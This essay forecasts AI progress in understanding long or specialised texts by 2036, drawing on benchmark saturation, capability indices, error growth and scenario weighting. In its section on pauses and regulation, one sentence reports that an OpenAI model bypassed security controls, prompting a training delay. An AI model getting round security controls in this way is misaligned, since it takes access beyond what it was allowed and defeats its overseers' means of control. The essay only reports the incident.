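NLPERF predicted missing entries in a table of existing results, not future results. When Xia and colleagues used it to predict how translation would improve with more data, its error was only 1.8 points for Turkish but 10 points for Portuguese. Its training data included only two other experiments with scores as high as the best Portuguese ones, so it had little basis for predicting them. A ten-year forecast is more like the Portuguese case, because the systems of 2036 will probably be unlike any in the data.

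### The test usually wears out first

The longest of these back-tests covers about a year, partly because few benchmarks stay useful for much longer. The table shows how quickly systems approached the ceiling on five benchmarks. Most of the dates are accurate only to the year.

| Benchmark | Launch | Near the ceiling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (nine language tasks) | 2018 | 2019, when researchers launched a harder successor | About 1 year |
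| SuperGLUE (harder language tasks) | 2019 | By 2021 | 2 years at most |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 2020 | By 2024 | About 4 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 2019 | 2026 | 6 to 7 years |

On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored over 86%, near the roughly 90% expected of human experts. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose even faster. The best score was about 5% at its launch, and QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, then declared it saturated.

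The two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected the questions in June 2026 and reduced the set from 50 to 43.

These five are well-known examples and may not be typical. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and judged 29 highly saturated. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers chose benchmarks that developers were still using, so the sample probably omits many old tests that had saturated and been abandoned.

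Their measure compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error, SE, which is the size of difference that chance could easily produce with a test of that length:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 if the top five models are practically tied and near 0 if they are clearly separated. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation.

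The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues count test items. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n items as though it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth best scores 90%. Treating the test as having about 32 items gives a saturation index of 0.93, which is very high, while using all 1,000 items gives 0.09, which is low. When they tried the full counts, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, though the ranking supports the claim that some tests are much more saturated than others.

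The index can also be high when the leading models are all stuck at a similar low score, which isn't saturation in the usual sense. Such a test can become useful again when a new kind of model appears, and the next model can solve a test that several generations did poorly on. ARC-AGI was one of the old benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues singled out as still unsaturated, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this model solved 97.5% of the first version in July 2026.

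Some common remedies for saturation didn't help much. Tests with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 tests were secret. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Larger tests and tests written by experts resisted saturation better, but even a test that takes five years to saturate covers only half of a ten-year forecast.

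### Joining many tests into one scale

One remedy is to connect tests to each other, so that a new one can take over when an old one saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

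where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit back into a score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

This method can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and α is 1 for both. Its capability is then 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2.2 units below the hard one's. If model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its capability equals that test's difficulty, so it is 2.2 units above A. The formula implies that B would score about 99% on the easy test. A computer program estimates capabilities and difficulties for all the models and tests at once by looking for the values that best fit the known scores.

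On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. To test whether such a trend could have been useful for forecasting, Ho and colleagues extended the trend visible in September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low because developers had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues chose that date because it would be the hardest test for the method, so the small error is encouraging.

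Epoch AI's published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on this index rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025. At that rate, the best model should have reached about 166 by September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167, so the trend held well, although the data used to estimate it already covered four of those 13 months.

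The choice of trend matters far more over ten years. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. GPT-5 is about 1.05 units above GPT-4. The earlier rate would bring a little over three jumps of that size in ten years, and the later rate about six and a half. It isn't certain that the pace changed, because in simulations of steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

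### Does a rising index mean better argument maps?

A single number is a reasonable summary if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Supporters of the index can fairly conclude that a large general improvement will probably show up on a task nobody has measured yet.

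A higher index doesn't guarantee better performance on every task, though. A correlation of 0.73 means that a model's rank on one test accounts for only about half of the variation in its rank on another (0.73² = 0.53). After removing general capability from the scores, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models did better at programming and worse at mathematics and images than expected from their overall level. Two models with the same index can therefore differ considerably on the task a council cares about. Epoch AI also warns that a specialised model may get a low index despite being excellent in its own field.

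The mix of tests is a more serious problem for a forecast about language. Ho and colleagues say their mix probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If most new, harder tests are in those subjects, the index will increasingly reflect progress there. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence without adding evidence.

One reason to take this objection seriously is that general-purpose models brought a jump in entity linking but not in drawing meaning graphs. A rising index would have been a good guide to progress in entity linking but would have misled forecasters about meaning graphs.

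A forecaster can deal with part of the problem by measuring how performance on the task varies with the index. Epoch AI does this for its benchmarks by fitting a logistic curve to the scores of models with different index values. Suppose a researcher tested three models on Mill Street exchanges, and those with an index of 147, 157 and 167 drew the correct map 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. If the index rises from 167 by 15 points a year, the curve gives about 83% after two years and 99.8% after ten.

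The two-year figure extends 20 points of evidence by another 30 points, and the index has recently kept to its trend for about that fraction of the time. The ten-year figure extends the same evidence by 150 points, to an index of 317, which no model has reached. It also assumes a ceiling of 100%, but disagreement among readers could make that score unattainable.

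## How wide should the uncertainty be at ten years?

The ten-year forecast of 99.8% for Mill Street maps had no margin of error, and it should have a large one. Someone who extends a trend from ten years of data should expect an error about four times as large at ten years as at one year. Experience with other technologies suggests that even this estimate is too low.

### How error grows with the horizon

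Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and nₜ is the shock, which has a standard deviation of K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a new process makes solar panels unexpectedly cheap this year, next year's change starts from the lower price.

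A forecaster doesn't know μ, so they average the last m yearly changes to get an estimate, μ̂, and project it τ years ahead. The error is then

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ of them contribute K²τ. The estimated trend is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. Projecting it over τ years multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ². Together these give

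variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets represents future shocks, which more past data cannot reduce. The τ²/m represents error in estimating the trend. It starts small but grows faster, and it exceeds τ once the horizon is longer than the record. The table shows both terms, in units of K², for a forecaster with ten yearly changes to learn from (m = 10).

| Horizon | Future shocks | Misjudged trend | Standard error compared with one year |
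|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 20 years | 20 | 40 | 7.4 |

The ten-year error is √(20/1.1), or about 4.3, times the one-year error. If forecasts of a capability index followed this pattern and were typically off by 3 points after one year, they would be off by about 13 after ten. With only five years of data, the ten-year error would be five times the one-year error. The forecaster would also have to estimate K from five changes, which makes the margin at every horizon less reliable.

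### How the formula did on real costs

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 series of costs and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant fall. These included transistors, DNA sequencing, milk, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. For each year in each series, they forecast later costs using only the previous five changes, then compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

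The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match these larger errors by assuming that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so that shocks cancel out less. With ten years of data, their corrected formula raises the ratio of ten-year to one-year errors from 4.3 to about 5.7, although the formula is only approximate for records this short.

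The test was easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each complete series, which a forecaster partway through couldn't have done. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. But the method still worked on the remaining series, even though some of them change trend abruptly. Forecasts from longer records were also more accurate, as we would expect if trends usually persist.

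Even a long and fairly steady record leaves a wide range of plausible future values. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules, which fell by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their formula gives a median price of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. They gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

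AI benchmarks fit this model poorly. Scores have a ceiling, unlike the logarithm of a cost, which can keep falling indefinitely. Converting scores to logits helps only if the forecaster knows the ceiling. The model also allows shocks in both directions, but a record score never falls. Many benchmarks saturate within a few years, so forecasters rarely have ten yearly changes measured on the same scale.

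Combining benchmarks into one index gives a longer record. But the formula also assumes constant drift, and the index appears to have risen about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that AI is harder to model than most technologies because it consists of many subfields with very different uses. The formula is therefore more useful for setting a minimum width for an AI forecast than for estimating the right width.

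### From a trend to a spread of dates

Suppose a forecaster gives reliable argument maps a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Going from 5 to 10 years and from 10 to 20 are both doublings, so these answers fit a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve. The chance of arrival within t years is

P(t) = Φ(ln(t/10) / s)

where 10 is the median in years, s is the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28, s is ln(2)/1.28, or 0.54. For seven years, ln(0.7)/0.54 is −0.66, and Φ(−0.66) is about 25%.

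Another forecaster might have the same median but think that the advance is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. If the yearly chance is f, the chance of arrival within t years is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ

A 50% chance at ten years requires f to be about 6.7%. The two forecasters agree about the median and disagree about nearly everything else:

| Within | Log-normal curve | Constant yearly chance |
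|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Almost 0% | 7% |
| 3 years | 1% | 19% |
| 5 years | 10% | 29% |
| 7 years | 25% | 38% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 15 years | 77% | 65% |
| 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| 30 years | 98% | 88% |

A constant chance suits an event that could happen at any time, such as a large software company deciding to give councils a tool it already has. The log-normal curve is better for an advance that requires years of accumulated improvement, because it makes early arrival very unlikely.

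The curves also imply different forecasts if five years pass without reliable maps. With a constant chance, the probability of getting them in the next five years is still 29%. On the log-normal curve, the five-year probability rises from 10% to 44%, because the slow early period is over. A sceptic might object that five years of failure should make people more doubtful, and neither curve allows for this, since both eventually approach 100%.

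One remedy is to reserve some probability for the advance never arriving. If that probability is 20% and the log-normal curve describes the other 80%, the chance at ten years falls from 50% to 40% and the median moves from 10 years to about 12. The forecaster can no longer name a date by which the advance is 90% likely to have arrived. If 20 years then pass without the advance, the probability that it will never arrive rises to 71% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)).

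The chance of meeting a ten-year deadline is especially sensitive to the median forecast when that median is also about ten years. On the log-normal curve, moving the median from 10 years to 8 raises the chance from 50% to 66%, and moving it to 12 lowers the chance to 37%. Few forecasters can justify their median to within two years, and the wording of a survey question can shift it by more than that.

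### How well have people judged distant events?

Trends are little help in predicting whether councils will trust machine-made maps, so a forecaster also has to rely on judgement. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record of such judgements for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from past exercises. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers could seldom compare the results with a simple baseline, which matters because a forecaster can be right most of the time just by predicting easy things.

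Many of the old forecasts were also too vague to grade. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year was for a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

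To get better evidence, Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins set out to check at least 400 forecasts and find out whether some methods, subjects or time frames did better than others. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which makes little sense for a forecast of the world's population in 2000.

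Other studies seem to disagree about how accurate long-range technology forecasts are. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found an average accuracy of 76%. It also cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which about 38% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% at longer ones.

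The grading rules probably explain much of this gap. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so an event predicted ten years ahead had to happen 7 to 13 years after the forecast. Kott and Perconti accepted any technology that existed by 2020, even if it had arrived long before. It could be a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use, in any country.

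A success rate of 38% may also be better than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster's log-normal curve is perfectly calibrated and gives an advance a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. If they had to name a single date, they would say ten years, and they would succeed only about 43% of the time by Fye's rule. If the forecasters in that study were unbiased, 38% would imply a slightly wider curve, with the 10% and 90% points at about 4.5 and 22 years. They may instead have been consistently too early or too late.

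Kott and Perconti's 76% needs as much care. Their graders were ten senior scientists who worked for the US Army. Where a source said that a technology was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti removed the condition and graded the statement that it would exist. Some of the "errors" therefore come from people who called a technology plausible but never predicted it. Kott and Perconti also didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. That omission matters for language, because many forecasters in the 2010s failed to foresee what general-purpose models would do.

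They found that forecasts were more accurate for technologies that gather or process information (87%) than for those with physical effects, such as laser weapons (65%), which is encouraging for forecasts about language. Albright found a similar difference in technology forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. Their book listed 100 such predictions, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that the future of computers was easier to foresee because they were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967.

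The best evidence on probabilities comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. Some forecasters were specialists in one of these subjects. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. "Base rate" is the score for giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened.

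| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: both groups | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Every group beat these base rates at ten years, which was an achievement because nobody could have known the rates in advance. On borders, the forecasters scored about a third better than the base rate at ten years but only about an eighth better at 25. Judgement evidently still had value over a decade. Specialist knowledge helped on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

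The study is too small, and its conditions too favourable to the forecasters, to settle how well people can forecast technology. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they concede that the questions were easy and the period calm. The nuclear results depend on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with more time, but language technology has changed far more quickly than national borders.

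Their forecasters also tended to raise their risk estimates too little for longer periods. If the yearly chance is constant, a 10% chance over five years implies 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave less than this calculation implies for the longer periods. A forecaster can check for the same mistake by calculating the yearly chance implied by each of their answers.

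### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability that, by the end of 2036, a machine will match trained annotators at mapping 500 new exchanges like the one over Mill Street. Part of the uncertainty is about what the question means. "Trained" could mean an afternoon's instruction or a degree in logic, and a machine might match one group years before the other. In the 2016 survey, the verdict on a group of forecasts depended on the meaning of "plagiarism detectors". Clear resolution criteria remove most of this uncertainty, and writing them takes almost no effort.

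Measurement adds more uncertainty. If a system would draw the right map for 80% of all such exchanges, its score on a sample of 500 has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a machine slightly worse than the annotators could pass by luck. Mistakes in the official answers can also raise or lower the score, and a larger sample won't fix that.

The error-growth formula describes uncertainty about the trend. A longer record reduces the part that comes from misjudging the drift, but not the part that comes from future shocks. The model may also be wrong because the drift changes, the score has an unknown ceiling, or progress on the index stops helping with argument maps.

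Forecasters can easily calculate the uncertainty in the trend and then overlook other sources of uncertainty. Suppose the capability index gains 15 points a year on average, the yearly gains have a standard deviation of 5, and the forecaster has four years of data. The standard error after ten years is then 5 × √(10 + 100/4), or about 30 points. If the index starts at 167, its 95% range in ten years is roughly 259 to 375.

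That range is very wide, but on the curve that gave 99.8% for Mill Street maps, an index of 259 corresponds to a score of 98.4% and an index of 375 to almost 100%. Excellent maps are less certain than these scores suggest, because almost all the uncertainty lies in the curve, which is based on three scores between 40% and 60%. If readers disagree so much that no system can score above 85%, the entire range of scores is too high.

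Two models can agree and both be wrong, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares cost forecasts based on Moore's law and Wright's law. Moore's law, in this general form, has costs falling at a steady rate over time, while Wright's law has them falling as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Combining models helps most when they are likely to fail for different reasons.

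### When a wide range still misses

A wide range can still be in the wrong place. Suppose someone in 2018 had given an 80% chance that each new AI benchmark would take between 5 and 20 years to saturate. The upper end of that range is four times the lower end, yet only one of the five benchmarks whose lifetimes were given earlier, ARC-AGI-1, fell within it. A calibrated forecaster would expect about four, although these well-known tests may not be typical.

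Even a respectable formula can give ranges that are too narrow. Farmer and Lafond's simpler version predicted only about half of the actual squared error. If the errors follow a bell curve, its 95% range would contain the true cost only about 83% of the time. By contrast, someone whose 80% ranges always contain the outcome is underconfident and could give narrower ranges without misleading anyone.

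Long-range forecasts about language also tend to depend on the same advances, as the seven from 2016 did. Several misses in the same direction are therefore a good reason to reconsider their shared assumption, but weak evidence about how wide every future range should be.

Forecasters also need to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and they can be well calibrated without doing this well. On nuclear weapons, the specialists and the other forecasters in Tetlock's study were almost equally well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.002 and 0.003 in their Brier scores. The specialists were better mainly because they could tell which countries were likely to act. At ten years, they gave an average probability of 62% to the events that happened and 4% to those that didn't, compared with 44% and 6% for the others.

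### Is a very wide forecast useless?

The forum post *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions, because so many uncertain steps separate the present from the outcome. A reader might similarly complain that a range of 5 to 20 years commits the forecaster to very little and is almost no help to a planner.

Tetlock's results are evidence against the strong version of this view, because opinions about the next ten years did better than a base rate calculated with hindsight. Narrowing the range to please the planner would also make the forecast worse. If the curve running from 5 to 20 years is right, an 80% range of 8 to 12 years will contain the outcome only about 29% of the time.

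A wide forecast can still be enough to make some decisions. Suppose a council pays people to map its consultations and must choose the length of the contract. On the log-normal curve, machines have a 1% chance of being able to do the job reliably within three years and a 77% chance within fifteen. The council can safely sign a three-year contract, but it should avoid a fifteen-year one that it can't cancel. The shape of the curve matters as well as its width. With a constant yearly chance, the figure for three years is 19%, which might justify paying a little more for the right to cancel.

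The complaint is fair when every option depends on a probability that the forecast can't estimate precisely. For a ten-year contract, the chance is 50% on either curve, and small changes to the median can raise or lower it a lot. The council doesn't need a better forecast if cancelling is cheap. If cancelling is expensive, a narrower range would be worth paying for, but only one based on new evidence, such as a trial of current systems on the council's own letters.

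## How would one forecast the next ten years?

Forecasting December 2036 from December 2026 starts with finding targets that machines don't clearly meet already. That rules out most short passages of ordinary text, so the four targets below involve long or specialised texts.

| Ability | What a machine must do by 31 December 2036 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | List the claims that two books on the same subject share, however differently the authors word them |
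| Entailment | Judge what follows from passages of law, medicine, engineering and mathematics, and keep the same verdict when somebody rewords them |
| Linking | Connect every factual claim in a 300-page report to the passage, table or outside source that supports or contradicts it |
| Structuring | Map the arguments of a book-length dispute, such as two historians' opposing books on the causes of a war |

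In each case, the machine must make errors no more often than trained people do.

### Settling the questions

An independent group could settle all four questions with similar rules. It would choose 30 books or reports published after the system's training ended, and the system would work on them without human help. Annotators with at least 40 hours of training would do the same work. For entailment, specialists would replace the annotators, and each item would come in five wordings. An answer would count as right only if it was right in all five.

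Five judges would then look for mistakes without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced each answer. A mistake would count if at least four of them agreed on it. The system would pass if its error rate was no higher than the annotators' average.

Judges are better than an answer key here because two people can draw different but equally good maps of the same argument. Requiring four of the five to agree also keeps disputed cases from deciding the result. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 models that represent texts as lists of numbers, and the people came fourth. But it warns that where annotators disagreed a lot, "superhuman" scores may show only that a model had learned a dataset's quirks.

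The criteria also have to cover the possibility that nobody runs the test, because long texts are expensive to annotate. If there is no result by the deadline, three people named in advance could estimate the answer from the closest published tests. Cancelling the question instead would discard the forecast if researchers had lost interest in the task.

### Are the targets still open?

The gap between current tests and the target is clearest for structuring. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, used a language model to find the parts of an argument, select the relevant ones and work out how they relate. They checked its output by hand on arguments from a textbook and reported "reasonable performance" on existing benchmarks, whose texts are much shorter than a book. *ArgBench* (2026) supplies at most 1,024 tokens of text for classifying part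 of an argument. That is roughly 750 English words, or about 1/120 of a 90,000-word book.

*GroundWork* (November 2026) says that models can now extract claims, premises and unstated assumptions, but that users still need to inspect, correct and revise the result. It offers this as a reason for an interactive tool, not as a measurement of how often models make mistakes.

Systems have quickly become better at linking expressions that refer to the same person or thing. In a 2025 contest on this task, the best system built on a large language model trailed the best specialised system by about 13 points on average. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026) describes a successor that removed most of that gap and ranked first on several of the longest collections. It scored 75.64 on average, but on data that developers can use to tune their systems. The target is also harder than the contest, because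 matching a claim to a table on another page takes more than recognising a name.

A text's length alone may no longer be the main obstacle to a model understanding it. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models such as GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 tokens or more, about the length of a book. Several do quite well, but performance "uniformly crashes" on harder versions of the tasks.

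*LongBench Pro* (2026) gives indirect evidence about paraphrase. Models averaged about 63 at finding evidence in long texts, but less than 55 at summarising them and less than 49 at tasks that required keeping track of consistency. Listing the claims that two books share requires all these skills. But the results date from January, and developers have released much stronger models since.

The evidence that the entailment target is still unmet is the weakest of the four, because Lappin relied on results from much older models. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (September 2026) proposes a way to find and compensate for gaps in models' knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that some researchers still see such gaps. But a leading model might already pass the test, so the forecast for entailment should be higher.

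### Weighting three views of progress

Errors grow so much over ten years that extending a single trend would give false confidence. A forecaster can instead describe several ways the decade might go, estimate the chance of reaching the target in each, and average the answers:

P(target) = Σ wᵢ × P(target given view i)

Here wᵢ is the probability that view i is right. The views must not overlap, and their weights must add up to 1. Three are enough to show the method:

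- **Rapid gains:** models keep improving at least as fast as they did between 2024 and 2026.
- **Steady gains:** they improve at about half that pace, as they did before 2024.
- **Stagnation:** improvement mostly stops by about 2029 for technical, financial or political reasons.

The weights and chances that follow are illustrative. Suppose the three views have weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the chances of reaching the structuring target are 90%, 60% and 20%. The forecast is then

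0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.57

The chance is below 100% even if models improve rapidly, because they might improve mostly at tasks whose answers a program can check. It is above zero even if models stagnate, because developers could still get more out of existing ones, for example by having them map one chapter at a time and check every link.

The same weights give different forecasts for the other targets:

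| Target | Rapid gains | Steady gains | Stagnation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90% | 70% | 30% | 64% |
| Entailment | 95% | 80% | 45% | 74% |
| Linking | 95% | 70% | 35% | 67% |
| Structuring | 90% | 60% | 20% | 57% |

On these numbers, each advance is more likely than not, but achieving all four is not. If the outcomes are independent within each view, machines have about a 32% chance of reaching every target and about a 94% chance of reaching at least one. Multiplying the four forecasts would give only an 18% chance of reaching every target, because it wrongly treats the outcomes as independent overall.

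An enthusiast might give rapid gains a weight of 60%, steady gains 30% and stagnation 10%, which raises the structuring forecast from 57% to 74%. A sceptic who uses 10%, 30% and 60% gets 39%. Moving ten points of weight from stagnation to rapid gains adds 7 points to the forecast, because the chances under those two views are 70 points apart. Moving ten points from steady to rapid gains adds only 3.

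The forecast depends as much on the chance of the advance under steady gains as on the weights. Lowering that chance from 60% to 40% would reduce the original forecast from 57% to 49%, and the forecaster would no longer expect the advance. Two people who agree completely about the future of AI in general could therefore still disagree about argument maps.

### The case for faster progress

The strongest recent evidence for rapid gains comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025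 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. It saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about that.

Other analyses of the data give less dramatic results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's analytical choices, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to these targets, since any company's system could meet them. Outsiders also can't fully check the findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

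A ten-year forecast depends heavily on why progress has sped up. If AI is doing useful research, each model can help to build the next, and the faster pace could last or increase. If the main cause is extra spending, the pace should slow when money, chips or electricity run short. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical essay from November, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be right, since companies can also spend more on staff and experiments.

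The essay's main argument is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using internal figures from Google and OpenAI, it estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may work up to ten times faster. The rest is still large enough that a high benchmark score may not mean AI can produce reliable argument maps.

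Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. This makes an early technical plateau less likely, though 18 months of one trend can't establish what will happen over ten years. If a forecaster moved half the weight on stagnation to rapid gains, the structuring forecast would rise from 57% to about 68%.

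### Pauses and regulation

Some of the remaining probability of stagnation should reflect decisions to slow down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the main stage of training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them bypassed security controls.

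These measures would delay progress only slightly over a decade. If Anthropic trained three such models a year, the waits would add up to 42 days a year, or about 14 months by the end of 2036. The actual delay would be shorter, because other research would continue during each wait and other companies haven't adopted the rule.

A long pause across the industry would matter more. Suppose the arrival date of reliable maps follows a log-normal curve with the same spread as in the earlier example, and the chance of having them after ten years of progress is 57%. A one-year pause would lower that chance to about 49%, and a two-year pause would lower it to 41%.

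The content of a rule matters as well as its length. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limits on how far machine intelligence should surpass human intelligence. The four targets only require machines to match trained people, so such a limit might not prevent any of them. A ban on training larger models could prevent them, unless developers reached the targets with existing models.

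### Why general timelines are only an indirect guide

The best-known AI forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their dates differ by more than 20 years, partly because they describe different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI researcher better than the best human teams | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
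| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| LEAP, an expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI that outdoes top-tenth experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |

In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be graded, Lee (2026) points out that the *State of AI Report* doesn't define AGI. LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does define it. The panel's median forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panelists answered before METR published its findings.

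Those findings had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate research. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecast dates had barely changed. Even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

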